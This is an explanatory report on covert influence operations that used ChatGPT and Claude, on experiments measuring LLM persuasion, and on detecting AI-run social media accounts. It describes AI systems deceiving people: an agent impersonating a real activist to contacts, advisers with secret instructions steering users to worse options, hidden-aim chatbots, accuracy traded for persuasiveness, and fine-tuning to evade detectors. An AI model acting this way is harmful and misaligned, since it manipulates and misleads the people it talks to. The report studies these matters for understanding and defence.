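OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published in October 2026, describes two operations built around false identities. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

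According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), operatives in the Russian campaign said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

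Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted that it placed in Category 5. Yet the operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write to their superiors about what they had done. A minority of the work was generating fake material, including supposedly leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of this material circulated online and led to fact-checks and official denials, according to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

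A single politician's response was enough for the higher category. Lautman notes that the operatives exaggerated some successes and took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The published articles and the politician's response are real, but the claim that several schools obeyed the fake instructions comes from the operatives' own reports.

The Russian operators also controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, through an invented person called Mia Clark. It paid real researchers in Latin America, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many of them original research, and people appear to have done much of that work themselves. Unsuspecting researchers had an advantage over a chatbot because they could interview experts and honestly deny working for Moscow.

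Another Russian operation copied other people's work. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examines the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from its website, 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, sometimes with the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to promote the site on social media, and OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category 3. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts as affiliates, but none of them had heard of it.

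The Iranian operation depended more on generated text. Its operators invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors, and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, but these drew few views, likes or replies, Antoniuk reports.

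This is probably the best evidence so far that a language model can widen a campaign's reach. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that ChatGPT had made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which a similar Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

But the writers fooled editors less often than the total of nearly 100 suggests. The total includes republished articles, and one of the invented journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without prior review by staff. An outlet's follower count also doesn't measure how many people read an article, so the real audience could have been small.

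### Influence for hire and other cases from Anthropic

OpenAI's cases could reflect who happens to use ChatGPT, so a second company's records are helpful. Anthropic's first threat report, in 2025, described a commercial network that sold influence as a service. Its *Countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds nine operations, listed here by operator and, where useful, target.

| Operation | Main use of Claude | Category |
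|---|---|---|
| Russian operative, Central African Republic | Writing radio scripts and articles, and managing staff | 4 |
| French advertising agency, six continents | Rewriting news for about 70 fake sites | 2 |
| Turkish technology company, Malaysia | Building a system to run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 |
| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Writing and editing news | None given |
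| Iranian state bodies | Planning campaigns and rewriting official material | 3 |
| One operator, rural Bangladesh | Inventing news in favour of an opposition party | 3 |
| Exiled Iranian opposition movement | Imitating an activist and profiling people in Iran | 2 |
| One marketer, Kenya | Writing political posts in batches of 50 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates officials | Managing about 300 influencer accounts and writing testimony for the United Nations | 3 |

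The French agency was a single customer of an AI company, yet its network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It often rewrote the same real news story with opposite political slants for different audiences. More than 250 fake accounts on X then commented on the articles. Anthropic believes the agency took whichever side its clients paid for. Most of the articles Anthropic found drew little response, although Anthropic also stopped the operation early.

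Anthropic noticed the agency's network, despite its varied wording, when the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Investigators also traced the sites to a single operator through their shared hosting.

The Turkish company sold a more elaborate service. It had loaded census data and millions of voter records into its system to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies, and it made up allegations against an opposition politician. According to its dashboard, the fake accounts had brought one senior official millions of views. Anthropic could not verify these figures, and the company had a reason to inflate them because it was selling influence.

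In Anthropic's cases, too, the operations that reached many real people mostly did so through a media outlet they owned or one that carried their material. The operation in the Central African Republic reached Category 4 because a radio station broadcast its material daily. A language model let one person write what would once have needed several people, but the station already had a transmitter and listeners.

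Some of these operations needed little attention from people. In Bangladesh, one program prompted Claude for a fixed batch of headlines, false stories and image descriptions, while another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube up to months ahead. The Iranian opposition movement used a shared AI agent whose lasting memory files let it keep producing material without someone directing each session, but a committee still approved content. None of the nine cases clearly amounts to the self-directed AI swarm that researchers have forecast.

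The Iranian opposition case also shows that the Breakout Scale is a poor guide to the danger a campaign poses to individuals. The agent read about 8,400 of a real activist's Telegram posts to copy his style, then held live political conversations with his contacts from a clone of his account. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise it was not him. The operation also compiled profiles of people inside Iran, including their arrest histories. Anthropic put it in Category 2 because its material circulated only through the movement's own outlets and accounts. The rating would have been the same if the profiles had reached the Iranian authorities, which could have put the people in them in serious danger.

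### What threat reports leave out

A company that makes a model can observe only its own users. Anthropic can often see an operation develop, but once someone posts the material elsewhere, it has to rely on public traces and other companies to track it. It found the Kenyan campaign after a tip from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used other companies' tools to make videos for YouTube. Different companies' reports may therefore describe different parts of the same campaign, or count one campaign twice.

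Neither company can see what operators do with open-weight models on their own computers. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen some banned or frustrated users switch to these models. The Chinese "cyber special operations" mostly used open-weight models, according to the user's reports. The most capable groups may therefore be the least visible, so the public cases could make covert campaigns look clumsier than they are.

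The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the full version of its September report, states that its examples are the most notable and novel activity the company has found, not typical misuse. The examples can show what is possible, but counting them can't show how common each use is. An apparent rise in paid influence services, for instance, could partly reflect Anthropic's interest in them.

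Even a company that wanted to publish every covert campaign would miss some, because much of what these campaigns ask for is ordinary office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a grey zone of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text or building a website. An operator who never mentions a boss, a target or a plan might look like any other customer.

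Low engagement is one of the more consistent findings across the two companies, but the campaigns they publish may not be representative. Companies catch some campaigns before they can build an audience, and careless operators are easier to catch, which would make published campaigns look weaker than average. If companies prefer to publish striking cases, that would have the opposite effect.

Governments occasionally provide evidence that doesn't depend on an AI company. In 2024, American authorities disrupted a bot farm of 968 AI-assisted accounts, so large sets of such accounts existed well before most of those described here. However, the number of accounts doesn't show how many people read their posts.

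Engagement is the wrong measure for harassment, because a private message only has to reach its target and a false complaint only has to reach the platform's moderators. Another Chinese operation that Anthropic disrupted had planned mass complaints against Uyghur journalists abroad. If it had gone ahead, people outside the platforms might have noticed nothing until an account disappeared. An insulting video with four views, however, may never have reached its target. Investigators would have to ask the targets to learn how much harm these campaigns did.

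## How persuasive is generated text, and does tailoring it to the reader help?

In experiments, people who discuss a political issue with a recent language model end up roughly 10 points closer to the side it argues for on a 100-point scale, and expert human persuaders shift opinions less. Most of that change fades within months. Giving the model information about the reader has usually added less than a point. But researchers paid nearly all of these people to take part, and anyone trying to persuade the public this way first has to get people to talk to the model.

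### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can turn people against the bus lane. They ask 2,000 people to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they agree that the town should build it. They pick half at random to chat with a model that argues against the lane, while the other half chat about something unrelated. Then everyone rates the statement again. If the first group now averages 42 and the second averages 50, the chatbot's effect is 8 percentage points.

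Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, so both should have about the same share of people who were already wavering. The control group shows how much the answers would have changed anyway, for example because of a story in the local paper.

An average effect of 8 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds, since everyone might have moved a little or a few people a lot. Other studies ask a yes-or-no question and report the share of people who support a policy, so an 8-point effect means that support changed by 8 people in every 100. The two kinds of effect can't be compared directly, even though both are reported in points.

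### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports probably the largest test so far. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part, and 19 models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinion by about 9 points. The study also measured how much several changes added to the effect.

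| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of one 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Training for persuasion (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.4 |

The estimated effect of computing power, a measure of a model's scale, on persuasiveness is clearest for open-weight models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way. Scale did not reliably predict persuasiveness among models that companies had trained for conversation themselves. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and probably about the same size, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points.

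For persuasion training, the researchers built a second model that predicted how much each possible reply would change the person's mind, and the chatbot sent the reply with the largest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 from about 6 points to 9, about the same as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. So someone who wants a persuasive model may not need a company's best one.

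The researchers also compared eight persuasion strategies. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from political psychology did worse than that basic instruction: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, a sympathetic style of conversation that draws on personal experience.

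Strategies that led a model to make more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The correlation was 0.76, but this estimate was imprecise, with a plausible range from almost zero to almost one. A model that makes more claims also tends to write more and cover more arguments, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the claims made the text more persuasive.

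All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

Opinions about candidates may be harder to move than opinions about policies. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* describes an experiment in which a six-minute conversation shifted support for an American presidential candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100. That is less than half the typical effect on British policy issues, but larger than the usual effect of a campaign video advertisement.

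### Against debate champions and canvassers

A model that is more persuasive than an advertisement could still be less persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in text conversations with British participants, without telling them whether their partner was a person. The human persuaders, who included debaters and canvassers, competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

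| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | Models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. After this coaching the model still led by 4.1 points. No human persuader's estimated individual effect was higher than the models' average.

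The models wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held a model to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. This is stronger evidence that quantity matters, because the researchers changed the quantity themselves. But the limit affected length, speed and the number of claims together, so the result doesn't show which mattered most.

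The rules may also have slowed the human persuaders, who couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as political campaign staff could. Everyone was talking to a stranger, and a neighbour of many years might be more persuasive than either a debater or a chatbot.

A final experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £820,000 for the charity in earlier years. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and the model raised it by 21 pence. The money was real, but participants had only just received it and the sum was small, so the result might have been different if they had been asked for £50 of their own.

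### Persuasion often cost accuracy

A model that persuades people by making many claims could do so with false ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues checked more than 466,000 claims, mostly with a web-searching model whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. About 81% of the claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive generally made them less accurate.

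When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Training open-weight models for persuasion lowered accuracy by a further 2 points. The researchers estimated that a model using the most persuasive combination of everything they tested would move opinion by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

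The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims. In one test, researchers told a model to use invented information, and it became no more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only about 2.5 percentage points, so the test had little chance of detecting a benefit from inaccuracy.

False claims didn't put the models at much of a disadvantage either. In the contest with debaters and canvassers, how strongly people suspected their partner of lying was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate. An honest campaigner against the bus lane would have to leave out a doubtful figure about lost deliveries, but the group that hides its identity could use it and probably lose nothing in the conversation itself.

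### Spreading and correcting false beliefs

The same approach can correct false beliefs. In *Just the Facts* (2026), conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 12 points when the chatbot could offer relevant facts and counterarguments but wasn't told to persuade. A chatbot told to persuade without using evidence or reasoned counterarguments was much less effective. In the counter-speech trials, volunteers and bots usually sent a stranger only one short, unsolicited reply, so those trials provide little evidence about long conversations that people join willingly.

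Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to discuss with a chatbot a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the chatbot to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. It was not consistently better at correcting false beliefs than at spreading them. People whose chatbot promoted the theory also rated the chatbot as more informative than did people whose chatbot argued against the theory.

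Some of the results favoured correction. Very large changes in belief were more common after conversations that argued against a theory than after those that promoted one, and a later correction could undo the damage from a misleading conversation. Conversations against a theory also made participants' mock social media posts much more accurate, while conversations promoting one had little effect on them.

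Telling the model to give only accurate information also sharply reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards could protect users of a chatbot whose maker wants it to be truthful, but they would not stop someone who chooses both the model and its instructions.

People can also undermine trust in a truthful chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT discuss an economic misconception with each of 2,144 Americans who held one. A one-sentence warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversations 28% less effective at correcting the misconception.

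### Does it help to know the reader?

In the large British study, giving a model information about the person it was trying to persuade increased its persuasive effect by an average of 0.43 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method of tailoring added more than a point. But in a well-known smaller experiment, personal data seemed to make GPT-4 much more persuasive.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for short online debates against either another participant or GPT-4. Everyone argued an assigned side, whatever they believed. In half the debates, the opponent could see six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

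When GPT-4 had personal data about a participant, the odds that the participant finished closer to its side were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no data. When GPT-4 lacked the data, the odds were 22% higher, a difference small enough to be chance. Having the data did not make human opponents detectably more persuasive.

Three things could explain why this result looks so different from the British one:

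- **The comparison.** The 81% figure compares GPT-4 that had personal data with people who had none, so it combines the effect of the model with the effect of the data. GPT-4's odds with the data were about 49% higher than without it, and this difference only just passed the usual test of significance (p = 0.04). Each version of GPT-4 took part in only 150 debates.
- **The data.** A lack of information can't explain the small gain in the British study. Depending on the method, its models knew a person's starting opinion and the reasons they had given for it, and some also had nine demographic and political details.
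- **The task.** Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. A model that can make only a few points may benefit more from knowing which to choose. The British models had up to ten turns, so even one with no personal data could learn what someone cared about by reading their replies.

Two other studies count against the last explanation. Hackenburg and Margetts tested single political messages in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024). Messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers, using information about them, were no more persuasive overall than generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues compared a generic message with tailored messages and with interactive ones. Neither kind was clearly more persuasive than the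 generic message. If short messages benefited greatly from tailoring, these two experiments should have shown it.

The most likely explanation is that the headline comparison made the effect of personal data look larger than it was, and chance may have added to it in a fairly small sample. The debate format could also have contributed, but nobody has repeated that format on a large enough scale to find out.

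Argyle and colleagues' result for interactive messages is harder to reconcile with the British study, where conversation was clearly more persuasive than a single message. The benefit of conversation may depend on the model, the topic or how the model uses its extra turns. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* also suggests that persuasiveness varies with the topic and that conversations may have an advantage.

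These experiments tested only part of what a campaign can do with personal data. In most of them, the researchers chose the issue in advance and the model tailored the argument. The group that opposes the bus lane can also choose who gets a message and whether it concerns deliveries or the school crossing. A parent might open a message about the crossing and ignore one about deliveries. Researchers can't measure that advantage when they pay people to read every message.

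### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to avoid the problem of paid participants by experimenting on people who didn't know they were taking part. From November 2024 to March 2025, they ran AI-powered accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The author of a post can award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The team's extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the method and results.

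The accounts answered 1,061 posts, with models writing the comments and a researcher reviewing each one. The team discarded posts that were later deleted, which left 478. It had assigned each post at random to one of three kinds of reply:

- For generic replies, the models saw only the post. These won a delta 16.8% of the time.
- For personalised replies, the models also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another model had guessed from the author's earlier posts and comments. These won a delta 18.0% of the time.
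- For community-styled replies, the team trained a model on comments that had won deltas in the past. These won a delta 9.0% of the time.

By comparison, 2.7% of ordinary users' direct replies won a delta. The personalised replies did better than 99% of regular commenters.

The comparison with people is weaker than these figures suggest. Nobody randomly assigned posts to human or AI replies. The human figure includes every direct reply, however brief or careless, while the models wrote 16 drafts for each post and another model chose the best. More than half of the posts dropped out of the analysis, which could have distorted the results if authors who disliked a reply were more likely to delete their post. People also award deltas publicly, in a forum that encourages them to change their minds, and may do so after conceding only a small point.

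The comparison among the three kinds of reply is fairer, because the team assigned those at random. Personalised replies beat generic ones by only 1.2 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. Imitating the community's style seems to have backfired, perhaps because past winners were poor examples to copy.

According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts also posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. These false identities raise ethical concerns and also make the results harder to interpret. Readers may have found a comment convincing because they trusted its author's supposed experience, and the published figures can't be used to separate the effect of that trust from the strength of the arguments.

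The strongest ethical objection was that users had not consented to an experiment on their opinions. The forum also banned undisclosed AI-written comments, and its moderators would have refused permission if the team had asked. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users scrapped study after backlash* reports that the moderators accused the team of introducing personalisation without further ethical review. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied the same question with a simulated version of the forum.

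The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study, although the principal investigator received a warning. The moderators demanded that the team not publish, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers abandoned the study. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a later paper on the accounts' tactics, notes that the researchers' names are still not public.

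The abandoned study never became a full paper, so its results should carry less weight than those of the published experiments. But it shows that a small team could keep AI accounts running for months in a busy forum. According to the abstract, no user raised a concern that AI had written the comments.

### When the persuasion is hidden

In an ordinary persuasion experiment, people soon notice that the chatbot is arguing with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared this with hidden persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. The first group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did too, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

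Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this definition, the hidden condition is closer to manipulation. Its users could inspect each argument, but they had no reason to think the chatbot was working towards a goal, so they couldn't allow for its bias or decide to stop listening. The bus-lane group hides its identity, so its readers can't do these things either, even if everything it writes is true.

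The gap between 1 point and 21 could have causes other than the hidden aim. The hidden chatbot would have had few chances to argue with someone who rarely mentioned the economy, while the open conversation was entirely about it. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The trial is therefore better evidence of what a biased chatbot could achieve in everyday use than of whether hiding an aim weakens an argument.

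Studies that isolate the effect of telling people a chatbot intends to persuade them have had mixed results. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that this disclosure made the chatbot less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, a similar disclosure made no detectable difference in conversations about conspiracy theories.

AI advisers with hidden aims can strongly influence the people who consult them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants consulted an AI adviser about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a friend. Some of the advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional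 ones, yet most participants still called them helpful.

This result is compatible with the eight-week trial. The participants wanted advice on which tracker to choose and probably had no firm view, whereas the hidden chatbot argued against political opinions that people already held, in conversations about something else. A covert persuader may therefore have more influence over a parent who asks whether the school crossing will be safe than over one who has been campaigning for the bus lane.

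### How long the change lasts

In the 2025 British study, about 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues waited longer, questioning 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations they could follow up, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

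The models still had a small lead, but most people who changed their minds during the chat had fully or mostly reverted. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months, when participants received another £1 to give or keep. A campaign would therefore do better to talk to people just before a vote, or to keep talking to them. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

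The lasting change answers one objection to these experiments, that paid participants may report a new opinion because they think the researchers want one. They would be unlikely to keep doing so ten months later.

Paying participants is a bigger problem for estimating real-world influence. People who sign up for surveys have agreed to give the chatbot their attention, often for a quarter of an hour, and may be more willing to change their minds than people who would never join such a study.

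### From one conversation to a whole audience

Suppose 1% of an audience has a conversation that moves opinion by 21 points, and nobody else changes their mind. The audience's average moves by 0.01 × 21, or 0.21 points. In a town with 20,000 voters, 200 people would have the conversation and the bus-lane group would gain about 42 supporters. If the effect then faded as much as in the ten-month follow-up, about six would remain.

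The 1% is an assumption, but it may not be far off. Some campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections used AI agents to text voters, and CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that only 1.7% of the voters one campaign targeted replied. In another case, just 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI, according to Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*.

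At a response rate of 1.7%, the average would move by 0.36 points if everyone who replied were persuaded by the usual amount. But many people send one message and stop, and those who continue may be easier or harder to persuade than the participants in the experiment.

Reach can matter more than how persuasive each conversation is. If half the audience used a chatbot that covertly moved their opinion by 1 point, the whole audience's average would move by 0.5 points, more than twice as far as in the first example. This requires control of a popular chatbot, which the bus-lane group doesn't have. A company that runs one could do it, as could someone who secretly tampered with it.

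The cost of finding willing listeners also limits the savings from automation. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both the cost of getting people to receive a message and the chance that they would accept it. Simon reports that they estimated the cost per persuaded voter at $48–75 with a language model and $100 with ordinary campaigning. That saving is useful to a campaign, but far smaller than the fall in the cost of writing the messages.

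Tadepalli argues that AI persuasion has so far failed outside the laboratory. He points to the low engagement of known covert operations and to the midterms, in which Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. The election results are weak evidence, since advertisements are not conversations and many other things could have moved voters. Polls that were off by four points also couldn't detect a shift of 0.21 points, though a shift that small could matter in the town with the bus lane, where 42 votes could decide a council seat.

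## Can accounts run by AI be told apart from people?

One short post rarely contains enough evidence to show whether a model wrote it. Twenty posts from the same account contain more, and a group of accounts can be detectable if they share links or reply to one another unusually often. But none of the methods described here is accurate enough to justify banning accounts automatically, and people also use models to write their posts.

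### Why short posts are hard to judge

A detector of generated text estimates whether a model wrote a post, not whether the post is abusive. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) describes two main approaches.

One detection method relies on predictability. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability, and it usually picks a fairly likely one. A detector can run a post through a model and measure how likely each word was. If the words are more predictable than people's usually are, it labels the post as generated. This works best with the model that wrote the post, but investigators seldom know which model that is, so they have to use another.

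The other approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of human and generated text. Such a classifier doesn't need access to the model that wrote the post, but it often does badly on text from models newer than its examples.

Both approaches need a fair number of words, because a short phrase like "thank you" is predictable whether a person or a model writes it. According to *CrisisFake* (2026), a study of detectors on short posts about disasters, statistical cues that work on essays or news can be weak or even reversed in such posts.

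Editing a generated post removes some of the words a detector relies on, and translating it replaces the wording the original model chose. Translation can also lead people to mistake a person's account for a bot. If a refugee writes a post in Ukrainian and has a model translate it into English, a detector may correctly conclude that a model chose the words, even though a person wrote the post and runs the account.

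### The botnet that posted its own refusals

Yang and Menczer (2023) found one of the first known AI-run networks through its operator's carelessness. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, they searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase that ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. They found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts. Most of the accounts were probably not bots, since 76 in a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people posting or sharing something ChatGPT had written.

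Some of the other accounts repeatedly linked to the same three obscure websites, including fox8.news. Someone registered all three within two days in February 2023, and they shared an internet address. Yang and Menczer identified the 1,140 accounts in their results that linked to any of the sites, and named the network fox8. Its accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and many posted stolen selfies to look like real people.

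Of the accounts' recent tweets, 1,205 revealed that a model had written them, and 81% of those came from requests for harmful or negative content. Harmful requests are the most likely to produce a refusal, so this doesn't mean that most of the network's output was abusive.

Existing detectors did badly on fox8. Botometer, which scores accounts on more than 1,000 features of their profiles, contacts and posts, caught almost none of the bots. Its developers had trained it before ChatGPT existed. GPTZero, a commercial text detector, gave the tweets scores near zero, even those whose text revealed that ChatGPT had written them.

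OpenAI's detector looked more promising when the researchers averaged its scores across each account's tweets. It reached an F1 score of 0.84 on 1,140 bots and 1,140 human accounts, but the researchers had chosen the threshold that worked best on those same accounts.

Yang and Menczer then applied that threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it labelled 815 (41%) as bots. When they checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand, only a few looked suspicious. Many of the wrongly labelled accounts had posted just one or two very short tweets, such as "amen". OpenAI has since withdrawn the detector.

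### What newer detectors can do

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) trained new detectors on harder examples. They had two open-weight models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, producing about 264,000 pairs of human and generated messages. They then compared their detectors with five existing methods on messages held out of training and on fox8.

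The table shows each detector's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen generated post (or AI-run account) higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Test | Existing detectors | Best new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Single posts, researchers' own data | 0.60–0.70 | 0.97 |
| Single posts, fox8 | 0.54–0.62 | 0.72 |
| Whole accounts, researchers' own data | 0.63–0.80 | 0.99 |
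| Whole accounts, fox8 | 0.67–0.86 | 0.99 |

The drop from 0.97 to 0.72 on single posts shows how much a detector can depend on having been trained on similar text. One existing detector scored 0.999 on data like its training examples but only 0.62 on fox8. Pooling each account's posts made up for most of the loss. With 20 posts per account, one of the new detectors reached about 0.97 on fox8.

On the researchers' own data, the best detector scored 0.92 on posts under 50 characters and 0.99 on those over 150. Text from the larger of the two models was harder to detect, and the detectors did much worse in Chinese than in the other 16 languages.

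The result for whole accounts is encouraging, but fox8 is an easy test. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge that the bots in fox8 used an earlier generation of models and had openly revealed that they were bots. The benchmark's human tweets also date from years before ChatGPT, and its bots wrote mostly about cryptocurrency, so some of the difference in scores could reflect the period or the subject. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) argues that benchmarks often overstate how well bot detectors work by comparing bots with randomly chosen people. It recommends comparing bots with genuine users who post just as often, and testing detectors on later data and other platforms.

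An operator can also make posts harder to detect by training the model further on ordinary tweets. Dawkins and colleagues generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics, some with standard models and some with models trained this way. Under ideal conditions, a classifier detected the standard models' posts with up to 99% accuracy, but it did much worse on the others. Standard GPT-4o, for example, wrote longer posts than people do and used far more emojis, and the extra training removed nearly all of both differences. The researchers also asked 250 people to judge posts, and they were right 54% of the time on those from the further-trained GPT-4o, barely better than guessing.

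Trokhymovych and colleagues left such models out of their study because they expected the models to need too many resources for use at scale. This may be true of training a separate model to imitate each person, but the general training in Dawkins and colleagues' study cost at most $26 per model, which even a small group could afford.

### How much twenty posts can add

Suppose 1 account in 100 is AI-run, and a detector is 1.5 times as likely to mark a post as generated when it comes from an AI-run account. The odds that an account is AI-run start at 1 to 99, and each marked post multiplies them by 1.5. One marked post raises the probability from 1% to about 1.5%. Twenty independent marked posts multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰, or about 3,325, which raises the probability to about 97%.

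This calculation leaves out unmarked posts, which make it less likely that AI runs the account. Suppose the detector marks 60% of posts from AI-run accounts and 40% of posts from people. Each unmarked post then divides the odds that the account is AI-run by 1.5. A typical AI-run account with 20 posts would have 12 marked and 8 unmarked, a difference of only four, and the probability would be about 5%. It would take around 100 posts, 60 of them marked, for the probability to reach 97%.

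Posts by the same author are also seldom independent evidence. If someone opens every post with the same stiff greeting, and the detector flags posts because of that greeting, twenty flagged posts may provide little more evidence than one.

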